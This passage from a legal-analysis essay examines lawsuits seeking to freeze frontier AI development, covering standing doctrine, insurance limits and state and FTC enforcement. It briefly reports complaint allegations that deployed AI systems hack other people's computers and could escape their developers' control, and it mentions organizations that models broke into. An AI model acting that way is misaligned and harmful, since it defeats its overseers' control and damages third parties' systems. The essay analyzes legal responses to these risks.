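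EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes a request to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing. A second request would bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the complaint calls unlawful. They include letting AI systems improve themselves, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

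Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. That year, voters limited private suits to people who have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the practice they are challenging. None of the nonprofits can say that a catastrophe has already cost it money, but EconoTimes reports that, according to the complaint, Irreplaceable moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks.

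That argument has good support in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), a doctors' group objected to an insurer's policy of discouraging referrals outside its network, and its staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding. The California Supreme Court held that an organization has lost money or property if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as that spending is separate from the cost of preparing the lawsuit. A year later, in the abortion-drug case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a group cannot gain standing in federal court merely by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

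The companies may object that a group whose purpose is to warn people about AI diverted nothing by spending money on warnings, since that was already its work. This objection is stronger against the Alliance for Secure AI than against a group that had to drop other projects. The companies may also say that the group spent the money in response to AI in general, not to the practices of each of the seven companies and foundations named in the suit. And they can ask California's courts to reconsider the *Aetna* rule after the abortion-drug case, though state judges don't have to follow federal law on standing.

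The companies would gain less than usual from moving the case to federal court, because they would then have to argue that the nonprofits had standing. Companies based in California also generally can't remove a state-law case from a California court merely because the plaintiffs come from other states. They would need another reason, such as a substantial question of federal law.

Even if the nonprofits establish standing, their claims will be hard to win. California judges can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to set complex economic policy, and an order freezing AI development would do that. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but objects that the complaint treats an incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers were skeptical of such suits. According to Bot Mutiny, no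 company had filed a response and no judge had ruled as of November 13.

A competing lawsuit has a simpler theory of injury. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI down, possibly harming paid subscribers. A subscriber who says she got less for her money alleges an ordinary financial loss, so she would have a much easier time showing standing than someone who says the same companies are moving fast enough to kill her, even though death is a far greater harm.

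### Harms that everyone shares

In federal court, the companies would probably call the nonprofits' case a generalized grievance, a complaint that belongs to the public as a whole. That description does not really fit, because dying in a pandemic started with an engineered virus would be a personal injury to each victim, however many there were.

Imminence is a much greater obstacle. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The Fourth Circuit thought a 33 percent chance of identity theft was too low, and Amodei's estimate has no date and covers many possible outcomes. A plaintiff could argue that courts should accept a lower probability when the harm is worse. The D.C. Circuit took that view in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), a case about the risk of forest fires, but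 other courts have not generally adopted it.

The best federal precedent for standing based on a shared risk is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts and others challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Five Supreme Court justices held that the state had standing because rising seas were already taking its coastal land, even though climate change affects everyone. American transportation produced about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, which the Court considered enough to trace the harm to the agency's refusal. The Court also held that a remedy could support standing if it would slow the warming without stopping it.

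On those last two points, plaintiffs in an AI case might do better than Massachusetts, because five companies account for a much larger share of frontier AI development than American cars do of global emissions. But Massachusetts had lost land, whereas nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe the nonprofits fear. Congress had also given the state a right to challenge the agency's decision, and the Court said states deserve "special solicitude," or extra consideration, when they sue. Private groups don't get that consideration, and recent majorities have not relied on it much even for states.

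Lower courts have also been reluctant to order broad remedies. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), 21 young people asked the court to order the government to plan an end to fossil-fuel emissions. The Ninth Circuit accepted that climate change was injuring some of them and that federal policy contributed, but dismissed the case because supervising such a plan was beyond a court's power. An AI freeze would be simpler to write than a national energy plan because it would forbid something instead of requiring it. But a judge would still have to decide whether each new model was "more capable" than the old one, and developers elsewhere could carry on.

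Yu and Hutson found no federal opinions about certifying AI systems as safe. They conclude that federal outcomes depend more on which harms existing statutes recognize than on where AI does harm.

### Insurance

Ordinary liability insurance cannot replace private lawsuits as a check on AI developers, because it depends on them. An insurer can discipline a developer without a lawsuit, since it may charge more for a dangerous system or refuse to cover it. But this insurance pays when the developer is legally responsible to someone. If victims can't find out who harmed them, or can't show standing, the insurer has fewer claims to pay and less reason to demand precautions.

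Insurance works better when the victim buys it. A hospital with cyber insurance still has to notice a break-in, but it can claim for it without proving which model was responsible. Its insurer can then look for the developer and sue.

There may not be enough insurance for the largest risks. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's November 2026 filing for its stock offering, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average cost is $1 billion a year, which a large developer might be able to pay as a premium, but insurers would still need $1 trillion if the disaster happened.

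### When officials sue instead

Government lawyers avoid many of these difficulties. California's attorney general and many local prosecutors can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost money or property. Any of them could bring the nonprofits' case without having to argue over diverted staff time.

Officials can also get evidence before they sue. According to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands on October 14 for documents about safety incidents. These demands work much like subpoenas. An agency that can compel disclosure before deciding whether anybody broke the law avoids the circular problem of needing evidence to sue and needing to sue to get evidence.

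Florida's suit against OpenAI shows how much pressure a state can apply. The state's attorney general sued in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the consumer-protection claims to state court in September. That month Florida also asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, but a company spokesperson cited by Bot Mutiny said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October.

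Voluntary commitments are a weaker substitute. On September 29, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks. EconoTimes notes that the accord sets no mandatory timeline and no penalties.

Government officials are better placed than private plaintiffs to deal with risks that everybody shares. They can investigate several developers at once and ask for changes that protect people who will never know they were in danger. But a change of administration can end an investigation, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the President has controlled the FTC. A settlement may also change a company's conduct without compensating the organizations its models broke into, so those victims still need notice and a right to sue.

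Regulators and attorneys general are least useful when the government itself uses the model. The FTC polices companies, not other federal agencies, and a state can't regulate how federal officials search federal files. A state attorney general who sues a developer over a dangerous model may also defend the state police in court when they use a model to search camera footage. People whom the government picks out in such searches will still mostly have to bring their own cases.
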